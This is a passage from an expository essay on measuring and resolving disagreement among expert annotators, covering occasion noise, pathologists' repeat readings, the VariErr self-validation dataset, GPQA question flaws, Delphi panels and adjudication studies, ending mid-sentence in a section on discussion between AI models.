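The total is 175, which is also the average of the variances of the four readings of film 1 (325) and film 2 (25). A real audit needs many more experts, films and readings, because some chance variation between two readings still ends up in the level and pattern figures.

Someone who had only the first readings would calculate a level variance of 225 and a pattern variance of 100, and couldn't tell that chance had inflated both. Most datasets have this problem, including HealthBench, which has no repeat judgments. In *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) measured level and pattern noise in questions used to test AI models. They note that occasion noise is hard to separate from the rest, especially when researchers know little about the annotators. The noise they found could change estimates of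 human performance by almost 10 percent in some cases, and estimates of ChatGPT's performance by more than 4 percent.

Occasion noise lets us calculate a minimum error rate without knowing any of the correct answers. If an item has one correct answer, an expert who says yes one time and no the next was wrong once. An expert who changes her answer on 20% of such items has therefore answered wrongly at least 10% of the time. A model can avoid this kind of error by learning an expert's usual judgment without the effects of tiredness or mood. The book describes this as "the model of you beats you", a phrase Wahid and colleagues quote.

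### Pathologists who read the same biopsies again

Forty-nine pathologists from eight US states diagnosed the same 60 breast biopsies twice, at least nine months apart, using one glass slide per case. The possible diagnoses included atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer) and ductal carcinoma in situ (cancer cells confined to the milk ducts). The last column of the table shows the rate at which pathologists contradicted themselves divided by the rate at which they contradicted each other.

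| Diagnosis | Agreed with themselves | Agreed with each other | Share of disagreement from wavering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | 92% | 89% | about 73% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ | 84% | 79% | about 76% |
| Atypia | 53% | 43% | about 82% |
| Benign without atypia | 84% | 77% | about 70% |

The shares are rough because they come from rounded rates and because pathologists may have changed their practice over the nine months. But they suggest that most of the disagreement came from the kind of inconsistency a single pathologist shows when reading the same case twice. Pathologists agreed with themselves only ten percentage points more often than with their colleagues. The gap would have been much larger if the splits over atypia had come mainly from settled but different definitions.

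This is more wavering than Kahneman and his co-authors would have expected, since they tentatively thought occasion noise was often a small share of total noise. The reason may be that a diagnosis is a category. A slight shift in a pathologist's impression of a slide will move a numerical rating only slightly, but near the border between benign and atypia it changes the diagnosis.

Pathologists can be much more consistent than this. In *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, pathologists on a training course judged whether the share of tumour cells carrying the protein PD-L1 was above a cut-off. They scored the same 15 samples on two days and agreed with themselves 95.9% of the time at the 1% cut-off and 91.4% of the time at the 50% cut-off. They had just practised the task, and some may have remembered samples from the day before.

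At the 50% cut-off, 171 scores went from negative to positive and 207 went the other way. Wavering produces changes in both directions like these, whereas a new standard would push most of the changes in one direction.

### How long to wait

Experts who are asked the same question again after a short delay may repeat their answer from memory, but after a long delay they may have learned something and changed their minds for good reasons. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves. Most of these repeated the items within a single session. Two that compared different delays, in one case up to a month, found that consistency fell as the delay grew.

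Standards can also drift during a long job. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) studied three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, as positive, negative or neutral. Agreement between the students fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the last, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two of them also gave longer and longer runs of the same label, which suggests inattention.

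Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 on tweets they labelled more than a day apart. Changing standards could explain this, but so could students comparing notes when they worked at the same time. Nobody labelled a tweet twice, so we can't tell how much each student's own standard changed.

### Can consistency separate ambiguity from opinion?

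Abercrombie and colleagues proposed diagnosing an item by checking whether annotators agree with each other and whether they agree with themselves when asked again. If they disagree with each other but keep their own answers, the item is probably subjective. If they disagree with each other and with themselves, the item is ambiguous or difficult, or the annotators were careless. If both kinds of agreement are high, the item is straightforward. Annotators should rarely agree with each other but not with themselves, and when they do, it may point to systematic errors or a change in values.

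They tested the idea on four language tasks. Two are usually considered subjective (judging whether a text is offensive, and whether it is positive or negative) and two objective (judging whether one sentence follows from another, and whether a word such as "it" refers to anything). For each task, they chose 50 items that earlier annotators had disagreed about, and 16 online workers labelled all of them twice, two weeks apart.

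The workers agreed with themselves 74.2% of the time and with each other 66.7%. By the calculation used for the biopsies, about 77% of their disagreement came from wavering, which is within the range for the pathologists. The researchers had expected people to be steadier on the subjective tasks, where they have opinions to return to, but the workers weren't. They were steadiest on the task about words like "it", at 80.5%, and least steady on positive and negative sentiment, at 69.2%.

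The attempt to validate the diagnosis failed. Two postdoctoral researchers labelled the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, and settled their differences in discussion with a third. These labels had no significant relationship with either kind of agreement. But the two researchers had agreed little before the discussion, with scores ranging from 0.47 on the task about whether one sentence follows from another down to 0.02 on the task about words like "it". No measure could have matched such unreliable labels well, so the result is weak evidence against the diagnosis. It is better evidence that even people trained in the field cannot easily recognise ambiguity by looking at an item.

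A more basic problem with the diagnosis is that experts can answer an ambiguous question consistently. Radiologists who have settled on different meanings of "pneumonia" will each give the same answer every time. The scheme would then classify the item as subjective, even though a clearer question would remove the disagreement.

### One truth for everyone or one for each expert

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, build the same distinctions into a statistical model. They describe the answer of expert i to item j on occasion t as

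Yᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

Here μⱼ is the item's true answer, βⱼ is the item's difficulty, ρᵢ is the expert's habitual tendency and σᵢⱼₜ is noise from the occasion. In a second version, each expert has a personal truth, μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, where δᵢⱼ is that expert's stable way of interpreting the item. Kahneman and his co-authors would call δᵢⱼ stable pattern noise. A panel needs to find out whether it counts as noise or as part of the truth.

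To fit both versions, they used Weber-Genzel and colleagues' VariErr data, in which the four annotators had reviewed their own and each other's answers. Under the shared truth, the label that received the most approval in the review was correct, and any other label was an error. Under personal truths, an answer was an error only if the annotator who gave it later rejected it.

Under the shared truth, ambiguous items had 9.05 times the odds of an error, and the estimates imply that ambiguity raises a typical annotator's chance of an error from about 6% to about 35%. Under personal truths, ambiguous items had 0.68 times the odds, and the implied chance falls from about 8% to about 6%. Chew and colleagues take this to mean that annotators found their own answers to ambiguous items coherent even when others disagreed.

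The definition of ambiguity produces some of this contrast automatically. An item counted as ambiguous if the review upheld more than one label, so it must have at least one answer that differs from the most approved label, and the shared truth counts that answer as an error. An annotator who upholds her own unusual answer also helps make the item count as ambiguous, so ambiguous items will tend to contain fewer rejected answers. The odds ratios therefore describe how the two definitions of error behave, and are not independent evidence that these items have several valid answers.

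The estimate of occasion noise has a similar weakness, because nobody labelled an item a second time from scratch. The two "trials" in the data are two ways of scoring the same answer, one of which takes the annotator's explanation into account.

Chew and colleagues look at whose answers each annotator approves to decide which version suits a task. A shared truth is reasonable if approval depends mostly on the item, because everyone is then struggling with the same hard questions, while personal truths fit better if it depends mostly on who gave the answer and on which pairs of annotators regularly approve each other's answers. The estimated variances were 0.94 for items, 0.02 for the annotator who answered, 0.23 for pairs and 1.16 for the annotator who reviewed the answer.

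They conclude that personal truths describe this task better, but the numbers only partly support that. Their own criterion required the variances for answer-givers and pairs to be far above the variance for items, but both are far below it. The largest variance is between reviewers, and a reviewer who approves more answers of every kind may just be more lenient, which is level noise. They also acknowledge that two annotators could agree regularly because they share a bad habit or the same training, and they treat the method as evidence rather than proof.

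### Borderline items and settled mistakes

Any of the four causes of a split can produce either steady or changing answers.

| Cause | Experts tend to keep their answers if | Experts tend to change their answers if |
|---|---|---|
| Expert error | they believe something false or always overlook the same sign | they slip or are tired |
| Information gap | they have a habit of guessing the same way | they guess afresh each time |
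| Ambiguity | each has settled on one reading | different readings occur to them at different times |
| Difference of standard | the item is far from their cut-offs | the item is close to their cut-offs |

In the urgency item, a physician might estimate the woman's risk at 0.4% one day and 0.6% the next. If the physician accepts a risk of 1%, she will say on both days that the woman can wait. If she accepts only 0.5%, her advice will change, although her estimate is no less reliable. A changed answer shows that the expert has no firm view on which side of the threshold the item falls, but not that she lacks skill or that the threshold is wrong.

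In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment with one of seven functions, such as "disruption" or "return". The expert did this three times per myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The boundaries were fairly stable, with agreement of 0.47 to 0.73 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but agreement on the labels was only 0.17 to 0.29.

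Many of the changes were small. In two of the myths, the expert went through much the same functions each time but often started a function one step earlier or later. This expert had also designed the labels, so unfamiliarity with them can't explain the changes. Three AI models were much more consistent when they repeated the labelling, with agreement of 0.50 to 0.85. But their runs were almost simultaneous, and the labelling has no correct answers, so their consistency is not evidence of accuracy.

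An expert can also give the same wrong answer every time to a question that has a correct one. Chew and colleagues give the example of an annotator without medical knowledge who twice marks as false the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of fractures. In the X-ray item, the two radiologists who said no may never have learned to look behind the heart, and if so they will miss the patch again next year. If one of the three who said yes then changes her mind on the second reading, giving more weight to consistent experts would move the panel towards the wrong answer.

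## Asking experts for reasons and letting them withdraw answers

Having an expert read the same item twice won't catch a mistake she makes every time, but asking her to write down her reason sometimes will. In the X-ray item, a radiologist who voted no might write "both lungs clear", while one who voted yes writes "patch behind the heart". If the first radiologist reads that note, looks again and withdraws her answer, she probably made an error. If she had already seen the patch and judged it too faint to count, she would have no reason to withdraw.

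Weber-Genzel and colleagues built a procedure and a dataset on this idea, both called VariErr, for "variation versus error". The four annotators were master's students in computational linguistics and the paper's first author. For each of 500 items from ChaosNLI, they chose one or more of the labels "follows", "contradicts" and "neither", and explained each choice in one sentence.

At least a month later, each annotator received all 1,933 explanations without names, including their own, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. An explanation is self-validated if its writer still accepts it, and peer-validated if at least two of the other three annotators accept it. A label counts as an error if nobody who gave it still accepts their own explanation for it.

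According to one text, newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents apiece. The statement was that they can cost as much as $5.

| Label | Annotator | Reason, in short | Who accepted it on review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows | 4 | A newspaper costs five dollars | Nobody |
| Neither | 1 | The text gives only a lowest price | All four |
| Neither | 3 | The text gives no highest price | All four |
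| Contradicts | 2 | The text says 5 or 6 cents, not $5 | 3 and 4 |

Annotators 4 and 2 rejected their own reasons, so "neither" was the only one of the three labels left. I think annotator 2 was right to withdraw, because you can't infer the highest price from the lowest. But two of the three peers accepted that annotator's reason, so peer validation would have kept "contradicts" as a valid answer.

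The procedure can also catch explanations that don't fit their item. For a text about Jesuits in Asia, one annotator wrote that the text and the statement both suggest the speaker does not understand. Nobody speaks in that text, so the explanation probably belonged to another item, and all four annotators rejected it.

In another text, Tommy brings a picture down hard "on his head", and the statement is that Tommy hurt his head. Three annotators said that the statement follows from the text. One of them also chose "neither", because "his" might refer to another man. All three stood by their reasons, so both labels were kept, which is the right result if the sentence is ambiguous.

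### What the review removed

| | Before review | Accepted by the author | Accepted by at least two peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 1,933 | 1,712 (88.6%) | 1,601 (82.8%) |
| Different labels per item | 1.76 | 1.50 | 1.28 |
| Agreement (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Part of the rise in agreement is automatic, because peers tend to reject explanations for labels they disagree with, and deleting those labels makes the remaining ones more alike.

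The annotators gave 878 different labels across the 500 items, and 749 survived self-validation, which leaves 129 errors. The paper reports self-identified errors in 188 items, or 37.6%, but 129 labels cannot belong to 188 different items. The larger figure probably counts every item on which an annotator withdrew an explanation, even if another annotator still defended the same label. So at most 25.8% of items had a label that nobody still defended. The peer results have the same mismatch, with rejections in 258 items but only 236 labels removed.

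Annotators withdrew 18% of their explanations for "contradicts" and 16% of those for "follows", but only 6% of those for "neither". In 92 cases, an annotator kept an explanation for "neither" that their peers rejected.

The "neither" label also makes it easier to tell ambiguity from error in this task than in many expert judgments, because "neither" is the correct answer when a text doesn't settle whether a statement is true. Radiologists who must answer yes or no have no such label. If the film was taken too early to show an infection, one may answer yes because fever and cough make it likely, and another no because nothing is visible. The radiologists have no reason to withdraw their answers, so both would survive review as if valid, although one is wrong about the patient.

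### Finding the errors without a second round

The review took each annotator about 15 hours, so Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested whether other methods could find the 129 errors. Each method ranked the 878 labels from most to least suspicious. They scored the rankings by average precision, which approaches 100 as the errors move to the top. A random order scores 14.7, because 14.7% of the labels were errors.

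In these tests from 2024, GPT-4 scored 31.3 after reading the explanations. Methods that trained a small model on the labels and tracked how it learned each one scored at most 22.8. Ranking labels by how many peer acceptances their explanations had received scored 46.5. But the top 100 labels contained almost the same number of errors in both the GPT-4 and peer rankings, 46 and 47 respectively.

Counting how many of the four annotators had given a label scored 40.8, compared with 32.5 for the counts from ChaosNLI's 100 people. Weber-Genzel and colleagues take this as evidence that a few trained annotators can beat many crowdworkers. But their definition of an error favours the count from the four annotators, because a label becomes an error only if every annotator who gave it withdraws. If annotators independently withdrew 11% of their explanations, 11% of the labels given by one annotator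 would be errors, but only about 0.1% of those given by three. The peer score has some of the same advantage, because it adds up acceptances over all the explanations for a label. Averaging them instead lowers the score to 42.2.

In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) replaced the people in both rounds with four open language models. The models wrote explanations for each label and then scored how well each explanation supported it. The prompt allowed them to skip a label they could not justify, but they still explained nearly three labels per item, compared with 1.76 for the human annotators. The best model scored 26.8 at finding the labels that people had withdrawn. Models have improved greatly since both studies, so these scores are a poor guide to what current ones could do. Any panel that uses models to supply reasons risks the same overproduction, and a fluent reason for an answer is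 weak evidence that the answer is defensible.

Models gave their own explanations lower scores when shown the alternatives. The average score, out of 1, ranged from 0.71 to 0.85 across models when a model scored each explanation alone, and from 0.50 to 0.73 when it was also shown its other explanations for the same item.

Zuo and colleagues also trained small models on the VariErr labels to predict how 100 people would vote on other items. Removing the labels that the human annotators had withdrawn made the predictions worse, and their distance from the real votes rose from 0.17 to 0.25. The withdrawals could still have been right, because the 100 people never reviewed their answers. Their votes therefore contain the kind of mistake that review removes, and a model trained without such mistakes should match them less closely.

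The 2025 Learning with Disagreements competition used VariErr for a different purpose, to test how well systems could predict the labels people had given. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports that 15 teams submitted predictions for four datasets. On VariErr, the best system had an error rate of 0.124 in predicting each annotator's labels, compared with 0.345 for always giving the most common answer. The top three systems in that ranking all used the annotators' explanations.

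But the competition used only the first round of VariErr, before annotators withdrew any labels. A system therefore gained credit for predicting a label that the annotator later rejected. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) also uses the dataset to imitate how each annotator reasons rather than to find errors. A model trained for either goal learns to reproduce an annotator's mistakes as well as their interpretations.

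### Sorting a split by its reasons

Even when nobody withdraws an answer, experts' reasons can show what kind of disagreement a panel has. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) asked three annotators per language to describe what Reddit comments imply about people and groups. For 47 English comments, the annotators then reviewed their answers alongside each other's, corrected their own errors and sorted the remaining differences.

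Depending on the question, all three annotators had originally given the same answer for 34% to 82% of the comments. Corrected errors accounted for another 2% to 21%. Many of the remaining disagreements were between compatible answers. For example, one comment blamed Turkey's president for abandoning secularism and asked whether an earthquake was God's punishment. One annotator described harm coming to Turkish Muslims, and the other two described bad conduct by the president or his government. The comment implies both, and the annotators differed only on which implication was the main one.

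When Schouten and colleagues counted corrected errors and compatible answers as agreement, agreement was at least 72% on every question. The annotators classified most of the remaining disagreements as subjective, meaning that they still disagreed but accepted that the other answer was based on a valid understanding of the comment. The sample is small and includes only comments on which the annotators already agreed about several preliminary questions, so it probably leaves out the hardest disagreements. People classifying their own disagreements may also prefer categories that don't imply anyone was wrong.

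In another form of this test, annotators point to the evidence they used. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines posts that annotators had labelled as hateful or merely offensive. The annotators had also highlighted the words that justified their choice. The paper measures the overlap between two annotators' highlights as the number of words both marked divided by the number at least one marked. The overlap averaged 0.586 for pairs who gave different labels and 0.568 for pairs who gave the same one, a difference well within chance. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different labels. The paper concludes that they saw the same evidence and applied different thresholds, which would be a difference of standard.

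The result makes careless reading an unlikely explanation, but it does not rule out other mistakes. Two people can mark the same slang word when only one knows what it means, and two radiologists can circle the same patch when one wrongly takes it for an old scar. A highlight shows where an expert looked but not what she concluded, so a panel also needs a sentence explaining her reasoning.

The sentence also has to contain the right information. In the urgency item, "chest pain, better to be safe" doesn't show whether the physician overestimates the woman's risk or is less willing to accept it. "Her risk is about 0.5%, and I send people in above 0.1%" would show which, because the physician's colleagues can check the first number against studies and recognise the second as a choice.

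Confidence ratings are a poor substitute for reasons. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) collected labels, explanations and confidence ratings from five annotators, without a later review. On a scale from 1 to 6, average confidence was 4.67 on text items that split three to two and 5.39 on unanimous items. Riedler and colleagues suggest that people can hold competing interpretations confidently, but confident mistakes would produce the same ratings.

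The same annotators judged each statement once against a text and once against the picture that the text described, and their explanations also revealed changes that their labels did not. Among the items whose votes changed, there were 391 clear cases of an annotator keeping the same label, and in 157 of these the annotator gave a different reason. Similarly, experts on a unanimous panel may have conflicting reasons, which a review limited to split items would miss.

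### Admitted mistakes in a science exam

GPQA, a 2023 exam of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry by David Rein and colleagues, used a simpler kind of withdrawal. Other experts in the same field answered each question, then commented on it after learning the writer's answer. Their answers matched the writer's 65% of the time. A mismatch could mean that the expert was wrong or that the question was flawed, so Rein's team read all the comments. In a quarter of the mismatches, the expert had admitted or described their own mistake.

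A quarter of the remaining 35% is about 9 percentage points, so excluding the admitted mistakes raises agreement from 65% to about 74%. The other 26% includes both flawed questions and mistakes that nobody admitted. Some questions in the 74% may be flawed too, since an expert can reach the writer's answer by faulty reasoning.

The makers then selected a subset called GPQA Diamond. A question qualified if both experts had answered correctly, or if one had and the other had made a demonstrable mistake. This is a practical way to keep hard questions while excluding disputed ones. Requiring both experts to answer correctly would have removed questions that one expert got wrong through carelessness, and those are the questions on which a stronger model can outperform the experts.

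### When experts yield or dig in

In all these procedures, experts may withdraw sound answers because their colleagues gave different ones. VariErr reduces this risk because its annotators, unlike experts in a live discussion, worked separately, saw no names and did not have to agree. But they could see how many explanations supported each label, so a lone dissenter could tell that nobody else had given the same answer.

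Because the annotators saw all the explanations at once, we also can't tell whether someone withdrew an answer after noticing their own mistake, being persuaded by an argument or seeing how many others disagreed. A panel could separate these by showing each expert only their own earlier reason first, then the other reasons with duplicates removed, and recording the step at which they withdrew their answer. I would treat a withdrawal at the first step as the strongest sign of error, since nobody else's opinion could have caused it.

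Withdrawing a reason also doesn't necessarily mean withdrawing the answer. In the Jesuit item, all four annotators correctly said that the statement contradicted the text. On review, one was unsure about their explanation, which covered only half of the statement. VariErr kept the answer because the others had explained it better. If only that annotator had given it, VariErr would have counted a correct answer as an error.

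An expert's admission of a mistake can also make a bad question look sounder than it is. One GPQA physics question asked for the Kraus operators of a quantum state, although these belong to operations on states rather than to states. It also contained a wrong formula. The first expert to check it admitted to a careless mistake and praised the question, while the second pointed out the faulty wording. The first expert's admission may well have been true, since the intended answer could still be worked out.

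Experts may also defend their mistakes, as experiments suggest that people favour an opinion because they think it is theirs. In *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, people estimated life expectancy in various countries, then saw their estimate beside an adviser's and gave a final answer. For one question in one experiment, the researchers secretly presented an arbitrary number as the person's own estimate and the person's real estimate as the advice. People gave more weight to the arbitrary number than to their real estimate. In two of the experiments, people who stuck more closely to their own estimates were no more accurate than the rest.

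These results support removing the names, as VariErr did, although an expert may still recognise her own wording after a month. They also suggest that rejecting one's own anonymous reason is stronger evidence of error than not rejecting it is evidence of correctness.

In their analysis of VariErr, Chew and colleagues estimated that the chance of a withdrawal depended strongly on the annotator and hardly at all on the item. By their estimates, a typical annotator withdraws about 7% of answers, one a standard deviation above that about 21%, and one a standard deviation below about 2%. With only four annotators, these figures are rough. The results fit the idea that most withdrawn answers are slips, which can happen on any item, but the annotators who withdrew more may have been more careless the first time or more honest the second. The number of errors a panel finds in this way therefore depends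 partly on who sits on it.

None of this helps with a mistake that every expert shares. VariErr misses such mistakes because it counts an error only when the expert who gave the reason later rejects it. Showing the reasons to experts from outside the panel is a better check. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), new experts reviewed the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond and marked seven as unreliable because they disagreed with the question's author. For several of these, one of the original experts had already expressed doubt about the answer.

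According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), the best model had reached 95.45% by September 2026, or nine wrong answers out of 198. If the official answers to the seven disputed questions are wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score 96.5%, and a model could score higher only by giving some of those wrong answers.

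## Discussion and adjudication among the experts

The VariErr annotators read each other's reasons but could not reply to them. In the X-ray item, a radiologist who sees nothing behind the heart may need a colleague to point at the patch and explain why it isn't a blood vessel. Adjudication, in which the experts or a senior judge review a split to settle it, allows that exchange. People who run panels mostly use it to get one reference answer per item, but how a discussion ends is also evidence about why the panel split.

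Adjudication can test why a panel disagrees. The experts first answer alone, then give each other their reasons, and then answer again in private, with "irresolvable" as an extra option. If the split came from an expert error, the experts who made it should notice and change their answers. If the item is ambiguous or the experts apply different standards, the panel should stay split or choose "irresolvable". Without that option, a physician who realizes that both answers to the urgency item are defensible would have to repeat her old answer or adopt her colleague's, and either choice would hide what she had learned.

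In practice, discussion sometimes brings a panel to agreement without anyone learning anything, or leaves it split even though one side is plainly wrong.

### The Delphi method

The best-known procedure of this kind is the Delphi method, developed at the RAND Corporation. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) presented it as a way to get the most reliable consensus from a group of experts. The experts fill in questionnaires over several rounds, and before each new round they see anonymous feedback on the group's previous answers, usually as statistics. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reported that the answers usually varied widely at first and then moved closer together with every round.

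Anonymity protects junior experts from senior ones, but the method still puts pressure on experts with unusual answers. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version in which the organisers ask experts whose answers fall outside the middle half to defend or reconsider them. Suppose five physicians put the woman's risk at 0.3%, 0.4%, 0.5%, 0.6% and 3%. The physicians who said 0.3% and 3% have to justify or change their answers, even if the one who said 3% is the only one who noticed a detail in her history. An expert who wants to avoid this work can move towards the middle, so the answers can draw closer even if nobody has heard a new argument.

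### Crowd workers who argue

In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) tested whether arguments make answers more accurate. Online workers judged whether a sentence stated that a certain person had lived in a certain place. Official rules settled the answer, and some were counterintuitive. For example, holding national office counts as evidence of having lived in a country, but working there does not. The researchers used 20 sentences that earlier workers had found especially hard. Without discussion, the majority was right on about 58% of them, and hiring more than three or four workers per sentence did not help.

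In another version, workers answered, wrote a justification, read an argument for the opposite answer and could then change their answers. They were right 71% of the time, compared with 59% for workers who only answered. Seven of those 12 percentage points came before workers read the opposing argument, so much of the benefit seems to have come from having to explain an answer.

Arguments also misled people. In an early prototype, almost as many workers gave up a correct answer after reading a bad argument as corrected a wrong answer after reading a good one. When the researchers wrote the opposing arguments themselves, workers changed their answers 46% of the time instead of 20%, but those changes were no more likely to be corrections. The complete system reached 84% accuracy, but only after it screened out workers whose justifications scored as too simple on a readability formula.

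Those workers read fixed arguments, but Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, let 316 workers talk to each other. One task was to decide whether Amazon reviews were sarcastic, though sarcasm has no agreed definition. The other was a fact-extraction task much like MicroTalk's. After answering alone, workers joined groups of three that included one dissenter. They discussed the item in two rounds of text chat under pseudonyms, and then each privately chose one of the two answers or "irresolvable".

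The researchers could check accuracy only on the 25 fact items that had official answers. Workers did better on these after discussion. In two smaller groups without discussion, 24 workers simply reconsidered their answers, and 26 did so after seeing who had disagreed with them. Neither group improved detectably. Learning that others disagreed seems to have helped little without their reasons, though a modest effect could go undetected in groups this small. The accuracy scores also leave out every answer that a worker changed to "irresolvable". If most of those answers had been wrong, dropping them would raise the average even if nobody had corrected a mistake.

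After the discussion, workers chose from a list of possible causes of their disagreement. Other things being equal, the odds of agreement were about a ninth as high if everyone in a group called the case subjective as if nobody did. They were a little under a quarter as high if everyone blamed fuzzy definitions or contradictory evidence as if nobody did. A good test of ambiguity would produce this pattern, but the workers chose the causes after they knew how the discussion had gone, and those who had failed to agree had a motive to call the question subjective.

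The type of task was a poor predictor of whether groups would settle a disagreement. Independent workers disagreed more on the sarcasm items than on the fact items, but groups settled the sarcasm items at least as often.

On the fact task, 49% of workers expected missing context to cause disagreement, but only 24% still blamed it after the discussion. Workers had to judge only what the sentence stated, so when information seemed to be missing, the correct answer was often that the sentence did not state the relation. Groups that blamed missing context were more likely than others to settle on the correct answer, while groups that thought the case needed more expertise were more likely to settle on a wrong one.

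### Sleep technologists with a rulebook

Trained experts with detailed rules also leave many disagreements unresolved. Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, asked 36 sleep technologists to classify overnight recordings of brain waves, eye movements and muscle tone. Each panel of three labelled every 30-second segment of one patient's night as wakefulness, REM sleep or one of three stages of non-REM sleep. Across the twelve nights, the panels disagreed on 4,543 of 10,349 segments (44%).

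The technologists then reviewed the splits one person at a time, under pseudonyms. For each new answer, they had to cite at least one of 36 rules from the official guideline and rate how well the recording met its conditions. After three rounds, 1,667 splits (37%) remained. That probably overstates how many could not be settled. Each technologist had only one turn, so the first to review saw the others' votes but not their reasons, and could not respond to the reasons they gave later.

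Disputes over whether a feature was present in the recording best predicted failure to agree. When only some of a panel cited slow waves, which are typical of deep sleep, the odds that the panel stayed split were about 170 times as high. A difference in work experience multiplied the odds by only 1.8. Part of the slow-wave effect is automatic, because a technologist who votes for deep sleep has to cite a rule, and the rules for deep sleep mention slow waves. A panel that stays split between deep and lighter sleep will therefore nearly always differ over slow waves as well.

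The finding is still useful because it narrows the dispute to something people can check. Software can measure a wave's height and frequency. If the technologists accept the measurements but still vote differently, they are probably applying different cut-offs.

Panels split more often on signal segments that mixed several frequencies, but they also settled those disagreements more easily, as one would expect if an expert had overlooked something. Disagreements over segments whose main frequency kept changing were harder to settle. A sleeper who passes from one stage to another within 30 seconds may fit two labels, but the form allows only one.

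The technologists could also adjust their own displays. Panels were less likely to agree when their members used different frequency filters, which made the same night's recording look different. In a pilot study, changing the display sometimes ended a dispute without further argument.

### Votes and discussion among eye specialists

Grading diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, requires a specialist to spot tiny bulges in blood vessels and small bleeds. If only one specialist in three sees such a sign, she loses a majority vote, but in a discussion she can point it out to the others. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, compared ways of settling such disagreements for training and testing an AI system. According to Schaekermann and colleagues' summary in the sleep study, discussion was better than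 majority voting at finding the disease.

This comparison depends on what counts as the right answer. Krause and colleagues note that people usually accept discussion until full agreement as the best source of reference answers. If the agreed grade is the reference, a majority vote can only match it or fall short of it. Trusting the agreed grade is reasonable here, because a bleed that everyone can see once somebody points to it is probably there. But a panel could also persuade itself that a speck of dust on the lens is a bleed.

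Experts who agree may have learned a senior colleague's habits. In *Intergrader Agreement on Qualitative and Quantitative Assessment of Diabetic Retinopathy Severity* (2025), two retina fellows graded images of 50 eyes, and a senior specialist settled their differences each week. After eight meetings, their agreement on severity was 0.91 out of a perfect 1. Their estimates of how much of the retina had lost its blood supply still agreed only moderately, at 0.49. The fellows may have become better at seeing the disease or better at grading like the specialist, and we can't tell which from the agreement scores.

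### Persuasion, deference and fatigue

As in the VariErr review, an expert who changes her answer may have been persuaded, or may have changed it only because she was outnumbered. In a discussion, she may also give in because a colleague is senior, or because it is late and many items remain.

When Schaekermann and colleagues brought three sleep technologists together in one room for their pilot, the discussion sometimes favoured the members who were most dominant or seemed most expert. The researchers saw signs of the same deference on a video call, so the main study used text and pseudonyms.

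The crowd-work study tested whether workers deferred to the majority. Of the groups that started two against one, about half ended with the majority's answer, and Schaekermann and colleagues took this as a sign that their procedure discouraged groupthink. But the other half includes groups that never agreed, so the majority may still have won most of the discussions that ended in agreement. The payment scheme also rewarded unanimity, since workers could earn a bonus only if everyone in the group chose the expert answer.

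A panel's confidence does not show whether its members deferred to one another. Schaekermann and colleagues cite research in which jurors who had to reach a unanimous verdict changed their minds more often and ended up more confident.

A more direct check is to show some experts only the votes and others the votes with reasons, as the crowd-work study did, and count how many in each group change their answers. If the two groups change equally often, the reasons are not persuading people. The panel can also ask experts why they changed their answers, and "I had missed the patch behind the heart" is much better evidence than "I was outnumbered". None of these studies measured fatigue, but a panel could look for it by shuffling the items and checking whether experts give in more often near the end of a session.

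### Asking several groups

A stronger test is to give the same item to several groups that have no contact with each other. If 60% of all radiologists would say that a film shows pneumonia, and panels of three each adopt the answer that most of their members started with, a panel has about a 65% chance of settling on yes (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4). Two panels would then agree only about 54% of the time (0.65² + 0.35²). Because each panel would end up unanimous, a hospital that convened only one could not tell from its verdict that another panel might reach the opposite answer.

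Now suppose that the 40% who say no are right and can show why, perhaps because they recognise the shadow as a normal blood vessel. Every panel of three with at least one of them ends on no, so 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, of panels do. Deference to the majority cannot explain why most panels settle on an answer that most individuals rejected. Deference to seniority still could, if the dissenters are also the senior radiologists.

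If separate groups reach different answers, the consensus within each group probably depended on its members. The item may be ambiguous, the material may not settle it, or each group may have followed its most forceful member. If all groups reach the same answer, they got there because of something they share, which could be the evidence or a mistake they all learned in training. Groups from different hospitals or schools therefore make a better test than several groups from the same one.

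Few studies have used this test. Schaekermann and colleagues had up to 16 separate groups discuss each of the ten most divisive items in each of their two tasks, but they did not report whether those groups reached the same answers. In the sleep study, only one panel reviewed each recording.

### Discussion between AI models

Discussion between models is easier to study because a program can log every change of answer. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, gave three language models, all much weaker than today's best, 1,189 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Kalshi about events that had already happened. The models received the same web pages about each event. In one system, the models answered separately and the majority decided. In the other, after answering separately, each model read the other two models'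 reasons, without names, and answered again.

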